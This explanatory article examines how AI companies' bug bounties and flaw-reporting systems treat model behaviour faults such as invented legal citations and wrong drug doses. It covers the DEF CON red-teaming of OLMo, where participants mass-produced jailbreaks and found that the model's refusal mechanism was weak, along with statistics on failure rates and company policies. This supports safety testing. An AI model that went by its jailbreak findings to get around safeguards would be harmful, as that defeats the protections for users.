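The researcher agrees to keep the fault secret while the company repairs it. A deadline stops the company from using that secrecy to delay the repair. In 2024 OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. Anthropic requires researchers to wait for its written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) sums up Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose.

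### When the fault is a tendency

If a programmer reports steps that expose another customer's files, anyone who follows those steps will get the files, and the steps will fail once the company corrects the code. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one bad answer shows that a failure is possible, but not that it happens more often than the developer already knew.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers containing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbots. The two court papers alone don't show whether the inventions were part of a known error rate or a sign of a deeper problem that the developer should have disclosed.

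Google's reviewers have trouble reproducing such failures. Brown and Jaycox explain that when a reported answer doesn't reappear, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in 100 attempts. At that rate, a reviewer who tried 20 times would have an 82% chance of missing the failure, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A failure can also disappear and return as Google retunes the model.

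Fixing model behaviour also differs from fixing a software bug. OpenAI's 2024 bug bounty policy excluded model safety problems because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". For example, retraining might cut how often a model gives wrong doses from 5% to 1%, but the reporter's original prompt could still fail occasionally.

The rule that only the first reporter gets paid also becomes hard to apply. If two pharmacists report wrong doses for two different drugs, they may have found one fault or two. Google had the same difficulty with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It excluded them partly because it couldn't devise clear rules for duplicates and because the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite.

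### Hackers against a model's documentation

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted a bounty designed to find tendencies in a model's behaviour. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that OLMo behaved contrary to its public documentation, known as a model card. The organisers had deliberately made the model card too ambitious. It described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with a second model, WildGuard, filtering out harmful requests and answers.

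Participants filed 200 flaw reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the fault was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the judges only the failures. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

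The judges soon had more work than they could handle, because assessing a flaw report is like reviewing a short scientific paper. They began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known type of failure instead of a pattern.

To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants submitted many jailbreaks, which they could mass-produce. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer, frustrated by the change, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 awards.

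A participant with a background in policy research made the discovery most relevant to professional work. OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and the participant showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with incorrect or invented content. The panel responded by ruling out legal advice in the model card, which did not affect OLMo's parameters. McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistakes, but it helps only users who read the model card.

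The panel also found a fault in the software through the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software instructed OLMo to refuse but didn't guarantee a refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of both models to benefit from the reports, but gave no before-and-after comparison.

The panel could call on legal experts, but many companies' bounty teams could not. McGregor and colleagues advise companies to prohibit any use for which they can't judge reports, and to tune the model to refuse it. A developer with no pharmacists could therefore respond to a report of a wrong dose by making the model refuse all dosing questions. This would prevent the error but also remove the correct answers that other pharmacists rely on.

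AI has since made it much easier to overwhelm reviewers. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google warned in March 2026 of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about bugs that didn't exist. By October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug.

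### What would prove a failure rate

The DEF CON judges' distinction between one failure and a pattern has a statistical basis. Suppose a model's documentation claims that it answers dosing questions wrongly 1% of the time. A pharmacist asks 100 independent questions and gets five wrong answers. If the claim is true, the chance of exactly k wrong answers is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

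where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are wrong.

| Wrong answers in 100 | Chance if the 1% claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 37.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% |

If the claim were true, five or more wrong answers would occur in about one in 290 such tests, so the pharmacist has strong evidence against it. A single wrong answer would be no evidence against it, because a model that met the claim would still give at least one wrong answer in 63% of tests.

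The calculation fails if the pharmacist chooses which questions to report after seeing the answers. Suppose the pharmacist asked 500 questions, got five wrong answers, and submitted those five along with 95 correct answers. The report would look identical, but a model with a true error rate of 1% has a 56% chance of giving at least five wrong answers to 500 questions. A complete log, like the one at DEF CON, would include the other 400 questions.

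Selection can also happen when everybody is honest. Suppose 200 pharmacists each ask 100 questions of a model with the claimed 1% error rate. The chance that at least one gets five or more wrong answers is about 50%. That pharmacist has a striking result to report, and the others have no reason to write in.

A pharmacist can avoid selection bias by using the first failures only to form a hypothesis, such as "the model ignores kidney results". The pharmacist then writes down a rule for choosing new questions, such as drawing drugs at random from a hospital's list, and reports every answer. If the failure rate stays high, the selection of examples can't explain it. The company's reviewers can use the same rule to draw their own questions.

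The questions need to be independent as well. If the pharmacist asks 20 questions five times each, one question that the model always gets wrong will produce five wrong answers. A model that fails on 1% of questions has an 18% chance of failing on at least one of the 20, so five wrong answers would not be unusual.

Even a sound test may not establish a flaw if the documentation is vague. A model could have a 1% error rate across all medical questions but a 5% rate on the few about patients with failing kidneys. The higher rate is reportable as a flaw only if the developer has stated what the model should do for those patients. McGregor and colleagues note that benchmark scores alone don't show users which tasks the developer expects the model to handle.

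### Where a wrong legal or medical answer goes

Most AI companies don't offer to pay for reports of wrong answers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no public reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific faults. Seven policies mentioned hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact), and only one of those accepted reports about them.

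The three largest developers' public programmes follow the same pattern.

| Company | What the public programmes cover | Jailbreaks | Wrong legal or medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws and, since March 2026, certain safety risks, such as attackers hijacking an AI agent | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | Not normally eligible; other channels exist for reports about model behaviour |
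| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Excluded; a separate programme on model safety requires an application | Excluded; people can email safety concerns |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail | Excluded | Excluded; the products have their own reporting channel |

OpenAI's policy on assigning numbers to vulnerabilities excludes hallucinations and refers people to "dedicated channels", which it does not list (OpenAI, 2025). In 2024 the company directed such reports to an unpaid feedback form and said its researchers could use them to improve the model, so the form had a more direct link to model training than the paid bug bounty did.

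OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), may also reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harming users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A wrong dose clearly meets the first condition. It would meet the second if the model got the dose from an outdated table, because the table could be replaced. The report would be much less likely to qualify if the model had the right information but sometimes failed to use it.

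The same programme requires attacks that hijack an agent to work at least 50% of the time. This rule doesn't cover dosing errors, but a similar threshold could exclude serious ones. The model in the opening example gave the wrong dose in six of 20 reruns, a 30% error rate that would fall below the threshold but would be alarming in a hospital.

Anthropic's separate model-safety programme requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a doctor who joined might be unable to warn colleagues about an unsafe answer. Emailing a report under the public policy is easier. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem but doesn't promise a reward.

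Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. It pays up to $30,000, but hallucinations don't qualify, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google still encourages researchers to report content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Dark Reading showed that Google's earlier rules also excluded factually inaccurate answers and pointed to a separate reporting channel.

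Piao and colleagues found that companies' most common reasons for these exclusions were a lack of demonstrable impact and the view that the behaviour was expected. They also examined 320 public incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned content safety. Bounties therefore pay outsiders to look mainly for other kinds of failure. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, covers model outputs that reveal the company's proprietary information.

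### One report for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues propose a standard report that covers all of these faults. They build on an earlier paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and define flaws broadly to include undesirable effects as well as security problems. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had no separate fields for the details that developers said they needed, such as the model version and whether the person used the model through a website or another company's product.

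Their form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The hospital pharmacist's report might contain the following information.

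| Type of information | The pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The model, its version and the hospital software that provided access |
| Flaw | Recommends standard doses despite poor kidney results |
| Harm | None so far, but patients could receive toxic doses |
| Expected behaviour | The statement in the documentation that the answers contradict |
| Evidence | The rule for choosing questions, every prompt and answer, and the number of failures |

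The reporter can download the finished report or send it to selected developers, security agencies and incident databases. The report is machine-readable, and the reporting site keeps no copy by default. Sending it to several developers matters because their models may have the same flaw, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The pharmacist could test three companies' models with the same questions and send the results to all three with one form.

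Longpre and colleagues also call for safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI faults but only 18% of the others. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A pharmacist who asks ordinary questions has little reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer, but could get into trouble with the hospital or a privacy regulator for sharing a patient's details. The pharmacist could avoid most of that risk by rewriting the prompts around a fictitious patient, if the new prompts still produce the failure.

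The extra work for reviewers is a serious objection to easier reporting. If somebody sends a worthless report to ten organisations, ten teams have to reject it, and AI can generate thousands of such reports. A standard form could make checking faster, but small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it. Medical and legal reports would also need reviewers with professional knowledge. The 32 organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted included AI developers, universities and security bodies, but no hospital or professional association of doctors or lawyers.

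Duplicate reports add to the cost of a bounty, but discarding them loses the count of how often a flaw was reported, which would help a developer decide what to fix first. A shared system would therefore do better to group duplicates than to delete them, and to count a report sent to several recipients only once.

Sharing reports can also help attackers, who could exploit a flaw before every affected company has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and that people could abuse the distribution system. To reduce the risk, they let reporters choose the recipients and don't store reports centrally. This means there is no central archive to steal, but a recipient could still leak a report. The danger is greater for security flaws than for wrong doses, which most users would encounter by accident.

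Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs.

### Clinicians test models for the US military

In autumn 2024 the US Defense Department recruited over 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, to test three popular language models for use in military medicine, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They produced more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the department's AI office organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, as a pilot for crowdsourced testing.

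Participants averaged about four findings each, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of prompts. The findings were only potential faults, and some may have been duplicates or harmless. Still, clinicians are more likely than hackers to notice that a fluent answer would be unsafe for a patient.

The department planned to turn the results into repeatable test datasets for future evaluations, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. This suits a customer that can't retrain a company's model but can test it before buying and after each update. The department does not appear to have published how many of the 800 findings led a developer to change a model.

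### How many reports led to a fix

Google has published the closest thing to such a figure. In the first year after it extended its bounty to generative AI, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six (roughly 23) led a product team to make a change that reduced the problem. The rate was similar for Google's bounties as a whole.

The figure provides little information about professionals' complaints, because wrong answers were out of scope. Google also didn't break the changes down by type, so an unknown number may have been filters or software patches that didn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish a comparable figure.

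Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, according to heise's news report *Google*. The payments show that the company valued the reports, but not that it fixed the faults. A more useful record would state whether each accepted report changed the model, the surrounding software or only the documentation. It would also give the failure rate before and after the change, measured on new prompts chosen by the flaw reporter's rule.
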